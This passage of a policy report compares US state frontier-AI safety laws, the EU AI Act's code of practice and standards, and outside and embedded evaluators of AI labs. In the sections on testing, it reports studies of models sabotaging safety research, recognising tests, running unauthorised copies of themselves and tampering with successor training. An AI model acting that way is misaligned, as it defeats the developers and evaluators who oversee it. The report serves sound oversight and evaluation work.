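Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the remedy is a fine. A company accused of misleading the public has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law lists no such defence for a company that breaks its own framework, so firm promises carry more legal risk than vague ones.

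### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's legislature initially passed a bill closer to SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills in 2025 had converged on transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was the partial exception, because it would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Lawmakers then replaced much of it with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law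 After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

Illinois followed on July 6. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the law differs from the two earlier ones mainly in requiring an annual independent audit. According to Dunne (2026), the three laws appear to be a coordinated set, in which California contributed transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audit. The table compares the texts of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315.

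| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| What the framework must describe | How the company "approaches" ten topics | "In detail" how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
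| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| State office's power to add disclosure duties | No general power | Yes | No general power |
| Breaking one's own framework is a violation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The framework requirements in California and New York are nearly identical, but New York's include the words "in detail", which the state's attorney general could use to challenge a framework that mentions every topic with almost no detail on any of them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' requirements identical despite this difference.

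New York's new office, within the state's Department of Financial Services, can write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. A company must file a disclosure statement with the office before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement covers ownership and contact details, so this requirement is a form of registration and gives the office no say over the company's safety plan.

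### A weak plan, followed perfectly

Suppose a large developer writes a forty-page framework that covers all ten topics. It defines a model as dangerous in biology only if the model can design and produce a new pathogen with no human help. Staff test for this once a year with a written quiz, and they count a refusal to answer as a sign that the model lacks the ability. The framework says that the company considers outside assessors "where appropriate", but the company has never decided that they were. The head of sales approves each release. The company does all of this as described, and truthfully reports that none of its models has reached the threshold.

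California's attorney general would struggle to find a violation, because the company has a document that covers the required topics, and it follows that document. The attorney general could argue that the threshold is too high. The law requires thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and a model could help kill 50 people long before it could make a pathogen by itself. A court might agree, and the legislature has instructed courts to interpret the act liberally. But the law doesn't specify how likely a risk must be before a threshold has to cover it, and the company would reply that setting the number was its responsibility.

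The ban on misleading statements is more promising. If the company announced that its model could not help anyone build a weapon, while its scientists had evidence that it could, the attorney general could sue over the announcement. The company could avoid this risk by reporting only the quiz score and letting readers draw their own conclusions.

New York could do more, though probably not enough. A plan as detailed as this one satisfies the "in detail" requirement, but the new office could make every company publish its test methods, including how it counts refusals. Any competent outsider would then quickly see the problem. It is less clear whether the office could also set a minimum standard for the tests, because it can only write rules to implement the act, and the additional requirements the act mentions all concern disclosure.

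The Illinois audit addresses a different failure. It could expose a company that publishes a strong plan and quietly ignores it, which California might never discover. The auditor must say whether the company has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls, explain any material departures and recommend better ways to ensure compliance. The act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the plan is any good. The company in this example has complied with everything. Its auditor would see the unredacted documents and might well remark that the quiz is useless, but the company could still get a clean audit and advertise it.

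All three laws can therefore punish a company for breaking its plan, but none clearly lets an official reject a bad one. Lawmakers had considered letting the state judge companies against an outside standard. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that a company had failed to take reasonable care, and under the first version of RAISE, that it had released an unreasonably dangerous model. The approval step that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed would catch a bad plan earlier, before the company released anything.

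There are reasonable arguments for leaving these tools out. An official who approves a plan has to understand it, and few officials know enough about frontier models to tell a demanding threshold from an easy one. Approval can also protect a company, which can later say that the state agreed to its plan. A reasonable-care standard avoids that problem but gives companies little advance notice of what they have to do, which was close to Hochul's complaint about the first New York bill. The weak plan is still unacceptable, because even officials who could not design a good biology test could reject one that counts a model's refusal to answer as inability to answer.

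### What happened in the first year

It is hard to say whether SB 53 has improved the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues published their low grades before the law took effect, so the grades are only a starting point. Three official reports, on safety incidents, employees' warnings and the law's definitions, are due by January 1, 2027, but none has to cover the quality of the frameworks. Singer and colleagues expect California's choices in implementing the law, including how much detail a framework should contain, to shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

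The most prominent accusation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk. According to the complaint, as summarised in *OpenAI appears to have violated California’s AI safety law*, the company released it without the safeguards that its own framework required at that level.

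OpenAI denied that the framework required these safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the company read it as requiring them only when a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this model could not do. The Midas Project answered that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. California's attorney general would say only that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

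The complaint did not establish a violation, and OpenAI's reading may be right. But the dispute shows a difficulty with enforcing rules that a company wrote for itself. The company can say what it meant, whether or not that is true, and it benefits from any ambiguity. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no similar rule for frameworks, and adding one would be a simple way to give companies a reason to write clearly.

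Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that violating SB 53 would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said a company must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not violate it. This slightly understates the law, which also prescribes the topics a plan must cover and requires companies to report incidents. But he is right that companies can choose how strong their plans are.

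### Whether transparency is enough

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, makes the best case for these laws. Bailey argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, and that transparency holds developers to their own safety commitments. A detailed rule about filters or test questions could be out of date before a court heard the first case under it. A company can revise its framework whenever its models change, and these laws require it to publish the revisions. Compliance is also fairly cheap. The California legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

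Support for this approach is growing among American states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. States would find it harder to agree on a particular technical measure, and companies can more easily follow a law that several states share.

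Some critics argue that transparency is not enough. Singer and colleagues write that risks that used to be hypothetical have since been documented, citing models that exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and broke into outside databases. They defend SB 53 as a first step but say that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, argues that AI companies need to make decisions in the public interest. Requiring companies to publish their decisions does not by itself ensure this. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as part of a broader shift from disclosure to independent verification.

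These positions are closer than they look, since Bailey defends transparency as a starting point. His argument about speed is a strong objection to writing technical details into statutes, but a much weaker objection to audits, because an auditor can check each year's plan in turn. Nor does it rule out a sufficiently general minimum standard. For example, a law could require that tests make a serious attempt to draw out a model's full ability, without specifying the method.

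The more practical problem is that Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028, and New York's office cannot enforce the act until January 2027. For now, anyone checking a company's claims under SB 53 depends largely on the company's own disclosures, employees willing to speak up, and small groups like the Midas Project that read the frameworks closely and complain.

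## Codes of practice and technical standards in the European Union

Like the three American laws, the European Union's AI Act relies on companies' own safety plans for the most capable models, but it also requires companies to assess and reduce certain risks, regardless of what their plans contain. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. That detail is in a code of practice for general-purpose models and, for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, in technical standards that are still unfinished or awaiting approval.

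### Why the law leaves out the detail

Since 1985, EU product law has set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained this approach in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Few legislators know how to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Legislators are also slow to correct mistakes. Amending the AI Act, mainly to move some deadlines, took eight months.

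The drawback is that unelected people write many of the requirements that companies have to meet in practice. How much this matters depends on each text's legal effect.

| Text | Who writes it | Legal effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory duty | European Parliament and member states, on a Commission proposal | Binding, with fines for violations | Article 55: assess and mitigate systemic risks |
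| Guideline | The Commission | Explains how the Commission reads the law, but does not bind courts | A company that modifies a model using over a third of its original training compute becomes a provider |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, with comments from companies and others | Voluntary; one accepted way to show compliance | The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
| Harmonised standard | Private standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Voluntary; gives a presumption of compliance once the Commission accepts it | The planned standard on quality management |

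A harmonised standard protects a company better than a code of practice does. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards explains that the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so public authorities have to show that a product breaks the law. The code offers no such presumption, and it states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The Commission could strengthen the code by giving it "general validity" across the EU through a further legal act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, reports that the Ombudsman asked the Commission in February 2026 to explain its reasoning on this. The inquiry also covered possible discrepancies between the code and the Commission's guidelines.

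### What the Act requires of general-purpose models

Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

Article 55 adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most capable models that could spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. That threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act has no revenue test, so it covers well-funded start-ups with no sales, which would be exempt from California's main duties.

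Providers of these models must test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack and theft. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but that the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Enforcement begins in August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect.

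### From one sentence to a release decision

Article 55 of the AI Act states the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks in one sentence. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) expands that article into ten commitments. Its Safety and Security chapter names four risks that every signatory must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

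1. It writes scenarios of how the model could contribute to an attack.
2. It tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing for abilities nobody expected. It then estimates the probability and severity of harm, though the estimate can be as loose as "moderate".
3. It defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It explains why its use of these tiers keeps the risk acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests underestimate the model.
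4. It goes ahead with development, release or use only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards or withholding the model, and then assess the risk again.
5. By the day of release, it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report gives its reasons for going ahead and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

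A company still has a lot to interpret. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template for the company's plan. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) warns that even this template may not fully adhere to the code.

The code also assigns responsibility for risk within the company. A board committee or similar body oversees risk management, and the executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive, who must not run research or products, monitors those risks. Someone else, such as a head of internal audit, tells the board whether risk management is working. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements. This division of roles is close to Thompson's remedy for the problem of many hands, which was to name the responsible people in advance.

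Putting it into practice seems harder. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that independent checks at frontier companies covered governance or compliance with the companies' own frameworks. More than fifteen months after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provided a legal analysis of these measures and a detailed checklist for assigning the roles.

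Applying the code would reveal many of the flaws in the weak plan described earlier, in which a company tested its model with a written biology quiz and counted refusals as inability. Such a quiz is not state of the art. The company would have to explain why it considers the risk acceptable unless the model can produce a pathogen without any human help, and why it used no outside evaluators. An official who read five random answers would probably notice the refusals.

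The code still has two weaknesses. It sets no number for acceptable risk, so the company makes the first judgement and the AI Office has to argue that it was wrong. The Office also receives the evidence late, so it can often object to a bad assessment only after people have started using the model. It should receive the company's general plan about a week before release, but the report on the model is not due until the day of release. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, with a shorter one in the meantime.

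### Who wrote the code and who signed it

Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, according to the World Internet Conference (2025). Nine of them led the safety chapter, under three chairs: Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna; Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The wider process had nearly 1,000 participants, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). The final version appeared on July 10, 2025, after three public drafts. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance.

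*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

A company that refuses to sign has the same statutory duties as one that signs. It must show compliance by other adequate means and report its measures to the AI Office. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code suggests a "gap analysis" that compares these measures with the code's. Companies that refuse may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office knows less about their measures. Meta can therefore decline to follow the code, but the Commission will probably still judge Meta's alternative measures against it.

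Signing is also a limited commitment. A signatory can withdraw at any time, and the Commission promised not to consider companies in breach of the code merely for failing to implement all of it immediately after signing.

### The AI Office and its advisers

The AI Office handles daily supervision, and the Commission has the formal powers to demand information and impose fines. The 2026 amendments expanded the Office's role. For example, it gained exclusive authority over certain AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, according to the Law and Internet Foundation.

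Three other bodies advise on the Act. The AI Board has one representative from each member state and helps national authorities apply the law consistently. The Scientific Panel consists of independent experts, who can send the Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Advisory Forum includes companies, civil society and academics. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the forum elected one co-chair from a digital-rights organisation and one from an AI analytics company.

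None of these advisers can block a model. The panel's alert is their most useful power, because it gives scientists outside the companies a formal way to report a danger to the regulator, which must still decide whether to act. The forum has had less chance to have influence, since it adopted its rules of procedure on November 16, 2026, sixteen months after the experts had finished the code.

Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. This criticism of the code is fair, because an official can't easily tell from a well-written report whether its numbers are right.

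### Standards for high-risk systems

A separate part of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and border control, or built into products such as lifts and toys. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must manage the software's risks, use suitable data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. It must also make the software appropriately accurate, but the Act doesn't specify how to measure accuracy or what level is sufficient.

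The Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details in ten areas. They set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its experts join through national standards bodies, and Euronews (2025) reports that 34 of these make up CEN-CENELEC. Seven Commission officials are observers who can comment on drafts but cannot write them or vote. Four organisations, partly funded by the EU, represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. One of them, Small Business Standards, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

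The work was due by August 2025 but ran late. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, blames the complexity of the task, limited resources, the need for consensus in an unusually large committee, and requirements that no existing standard covered. The committee couldn't simply adopt the international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, as its quality-management standard, because the Commission had found that the standard and the Act were based on fundamentally different ideas of risk. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and the way they fitted together.

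In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to finish the standards by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts already active in the committee would complete six of the most delayed drafts. Each draft would still go to public consultation, but if the result was positive, the organisations would skip the final vote and save any comments for the next version. This was a reasonable way to gain time, but flaws correctly identified during the consultation could remain in the published standard. According to Smith, arguments about working methods, participation and governance divided the hundreds of experts involved.

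Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" as a fallback. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

### How the deadlines moved

Without a change in the law, companies would have had to meet most of the high-risk requirements from August 2, 2026, with no harmonised standards to follow. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. According to Cooley, the final text took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline.

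Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the rules for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, will apply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI built into regulated products will apply from August 2, 2028, a delay of 12 months. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force, and the amendments added two prohibited practices.

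The Commission originally proposed making the start date depend on when standards and other guidance were ready, with the dates in 2027 and 2028 as the latest possible. Parliament and the member states fixed the dates instead. This was an improvement, because under the proposal the start of a public law would have depended partly on a private committee's progress. But the delay still leaves people such as job applicants without these protections for another 16 months. Even after the committee finishes a standard, companies that follow it won't be presumed compliant until the Commission has reviewed and accepted it.

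### Whether industry captured the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions bend toward the interests of those it regulates. It can happen without bribery, for example when officials depend on companies for information or hear from them far more often than from anyone else. Evidence that companies had access or benefited from a decision is not enough to prove capture. It must also be likely that their influence changed the result and that the change lacks a good public justification.

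Model providers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs drafting the code, in addition to the meetings open to other participants. The drafts also changed in ways that critics disliked. The first, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies had to address. The third, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks for companies to consider. The final code names four risks that companies must always address, and discrimination is not one of them, though companies must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

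This change has a respectable legal reason. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, but a simple hiring program can also discriminate, and the high-risk rules are meant to deal with such programs. That reason weakened when the Omnibus postponed those rules until December 2027.

The first draft also listed the automation of AI research as a systemic risk, but the final list of four does not. Companies must still tell the AI Office how they plan to use other AI models to develop a model further over the next six months. The omission looks more serious now that Anthropic says it has met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. There is no clear evidence that companies caused the omission.

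Other parts of the final code seem unlikely to have come from industry. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They must also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. Meta refused to sign because it believed the code went far beyond the Act, which also suggests that the industry did not write the rules for itself.

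Companies may later influence what the code requires in a subtler way, because its glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as best at a given time. If all the leading companies test for a danger badly, their methods could become the benchmark. The code often demands the "state of the art", which should limit this problem, but the AI Office will need experts who can recognise better methods than the ones companies use.

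The charge of capture is harder to assess for the standards, because much of the work is private. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated JTC 21. By its own count, published in January 2025, just over half of the members worked for companies or consultancies. The Commission pointed to a survey by the committee's inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half.

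Neither figure is conclusive, because an independent consultant may have corporate clients, which the complainant wanted consultants to disclose. The Commission lacked the data to refute the charge. It admitted that it holds no official statistics and that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

Companies also wanted the high-risk rules delayed. In July 2025 dozens of European firms, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. They got part of what they wanted, but this doesn't show that their experts slowed the committee down. The reasons Smith gives could explain much of the delay, and large companies also lose when nobody knows how to comply.

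The Commission mainly replies that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that private companies are the main users of those specifications. This is a strong argument for including companies, because a committee that had never built a hiring system might demand logs that no system can produce, or a measure of accuracy that is easy to manipulate. Companies also have different interests, and a small firm that buys a model from Google may want very different rules than Google does. But none of this is a reason to keep the public from knowing who the experts work for.

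In an April letter to the Commission, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho raised the lack of public access to the committee's agendas, minutes and membership. She called these significant issues because harmonised standards form part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights. The Commission had argued that standards become part of EU law only when it accepts the finished versions, and that releasing working documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. Even if the Commission is right about the law, outsiders have their best chance to influence a standard before it is finished.

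The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on November 25, 2026 without finding maladministration by the European Commission. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness. This outcome seems about right on the evidence so far, which shows that companies could capture the process without outsiders noticing, but not that they have.

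The Commission has also proposed a new standardisation regulation that would add transparency and inclusivity requirements (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it, so JTC 21 will probably finish its first AI standards under the current rules.

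## Outside evaluators and auditors

To find out whether a company's safety report is accurate, someone has to examine the model, the test records or the company itself. A few nonprofits, firms and government institutes now do this, usually with access the company has agreed to give.

### Four kinds of check

Testing and auditing are different ways to check a developer's claim about a model, such as the claim that it cannot help anyone make a pathogen. People often use the two terms interchangeably.

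- A model evaluation tests what the model can do or tends to do. SecureBio might ask it several hundred biology questions and report a score.
- An internal audit is a check by company staff who do not answer to the people they are checking. They might ask whether the biology team ran the tests that the company's framework promised, and report to the board.
- An outside audit is a check by people who do not work for the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define it as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using non-public information.
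- A government test is an evaluation run by officials, who may know things about weapons that private testers are not allowed to know.

A model can do well in an evaluation even if the company's claim is false. The company might have given the tester a weaker version of the model, or left out an earlier test that went badly. An evaluator who sees only the model can't tell, but an auditor who sees the company's records might.

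Some outside work falls between evaluation and auditing. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a malicious user could do. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company therefore asked outside assessors to review its methods and results, changed the procedure after hearing their comments, and explained why it rejected other recommendations. This was close to an audit because outsiders examined how the company had reached its conclusion, but OpenAI chose the reviewers and decided which criticisms to accept.

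### The regulator, the intermediary and the target

In 2017 the political scientists Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal proposed a simple model of regulation through third parties. A regulator makes rules, a target must follow them, and an intermediary helps the regulator influence the target. Accounting firms act as intermediaries when they check a listed company's books. Regulators rely on intermediaries when they lack the expertise, staff or access to do the work themselves, and for frontier AI they often lack all three.

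The intermediary may start to favour the target, especially if the target pays it. It may also know so much more than the regulator that the regulator cannot judge the quality of its work.

Most outside checks on frontier AI so far have involved a company and an evaluator but no regulator. When Anthropic invited METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine it, no official had to approve the terms or act on the results. The Illinois audit will add a regulator from 2028, when state law will require it. The EU already has stronger powers under Article 92 of the AI Act, which lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access.

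### What government testers may do

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, tests models, develops new test methods and publishes research. No British statute gives it the power to make a company hand over a model, to fine a company or to stop a release. A good test result does not certify that a model is safe.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, would try to sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. They found no confirmed cases. They also studied whether the models could tell a test from real use, because a model that can tell might behave well only during tests.

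The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement agency within the Commerce Department. It tests models for national security risks, mainly under voluntary agreements with developers, and helps develop standards. It has no authority of its own to license models or punish companies. The Commerce Department has wider powers, as its June order to Anthropic showed, so it may be able to act on the centre's findings.

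Government testers don't need the companies' money, and they can work with classified information about weapons. But as long as access is voluntary, a company that dislikes a result can share less next time. A legal right to test models, like the one the EU has, would remove this problem.

### How much an audit can establish

The significance of passing an audit depends on what the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this.

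| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One system, for a limited time, with some non-public information and heavy reliance on what the company provides | Mainly whether that system has certain properties | Yes, the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, including about the organisation | Whether the company as a whole manages its risks, with less reliance on its own statements | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
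| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Much the same, taking far fewer of the company's statements on trust | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough, on a continuing basis, to detect deliberate deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | No |

The highest level is difficult because a dishonest company could show an auditor accurate records of nine training runs and leave out the tenth. To rule this out, the auditor would need an independent way to account for the company's computing power. Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists and governments to fund research on such methods.

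The paper also argues that audit findings should expire. A conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so an auditor should list the assumptions behind it and withdraw it when they no longer hold. This is a realistic worry, since SecureBio's tests of Opus 5.5 found that its handling of harmless biology prompts changed substantially within a week. The paper recommends automated monitoring for parts that change quickly, a fresh review after a major release or incident, and occasional deep assessments of slower-moving areas such as governance.

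Several of the paper's many contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work if governments followed the paper's advice. The levels are still useful because they make it harder for a company to pass off a brief test of one model as an audit of everything the company does.

### Why testing the finished model misses risks

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) identifies three problems with this approach.

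By the time outside testers see a model, the company may have used it internally for a long time. During that time, a model with harmful goals could run unauthorised copies of itself on the company's computers or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, because those problems arose much earlier in development.

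Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A tester who only exchanges messages with a model can't learn whether the company monitors all uses of it or whether anyone responds to alarms.

The remaining problem is evaluation awareness. If a model recognises that it is being tested, its good behaviour reveals little about how it will act otherwise. Evaluators with access to training records and internal use can see how the model behaved outside their tests. This does not fully solve the problem, because a model may also suspect that its everyday work is being watched.

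Access to unreleased models can also change an evaluator's conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that once Anthropic's internal models are included, one can no longer argue that the pace of progress had not changed apart from one jump. Someone looking only at the public models could still argue this.

### Evaluators inside the companies

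In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give embedded evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Both companies have since begun to let outsiders in, on different terms.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It said it wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

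OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as partners. The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest published terms. Details for METR come from Anthropic, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Details for the other two come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's statements about publication, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

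| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Members whom OpenAI has approved |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Anthropic's pledge | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, including internal tools | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one unreleased, with their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests |
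| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions | Two public reports | One public report, on released models only |

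METR, one of the other two evaluators at OpenAI, will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also made a preliminary agreement on a further test of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. It will also publish some of those findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. That seems right, and while there is nothing wrong with contract work, it should not count as an independent check.

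Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the arrangements fall short of the access OpenAI promised, and he reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Transluce also acknowledges in its announcement that the pilot is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027, so the pilot may be a step toward the promised access.

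OpenAI doesn't let Apollo publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects the company from gossip, but a company might also decline to confirm something true and embarrassing. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI refused. OpenAI also bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, although embedded evaluators are best placed to examine these models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, but the public won't see the results about internal-only models.

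Even so, the terms are much better than they were a year ago. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, both the outputs of unreleased models and the contract's terms were confidential. Outside assessors needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had the final say over what material from outside testers went into its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Apollo and Transluce can now tell the public what OpenAI kept from them and how this affected their conclusions.

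### METR's study of research at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. METR investigated more deeply than most outsiders have been able to at an AI company, but the published version shows how little of the evidence may reach the public.

METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

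The main published calculation uses an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two.

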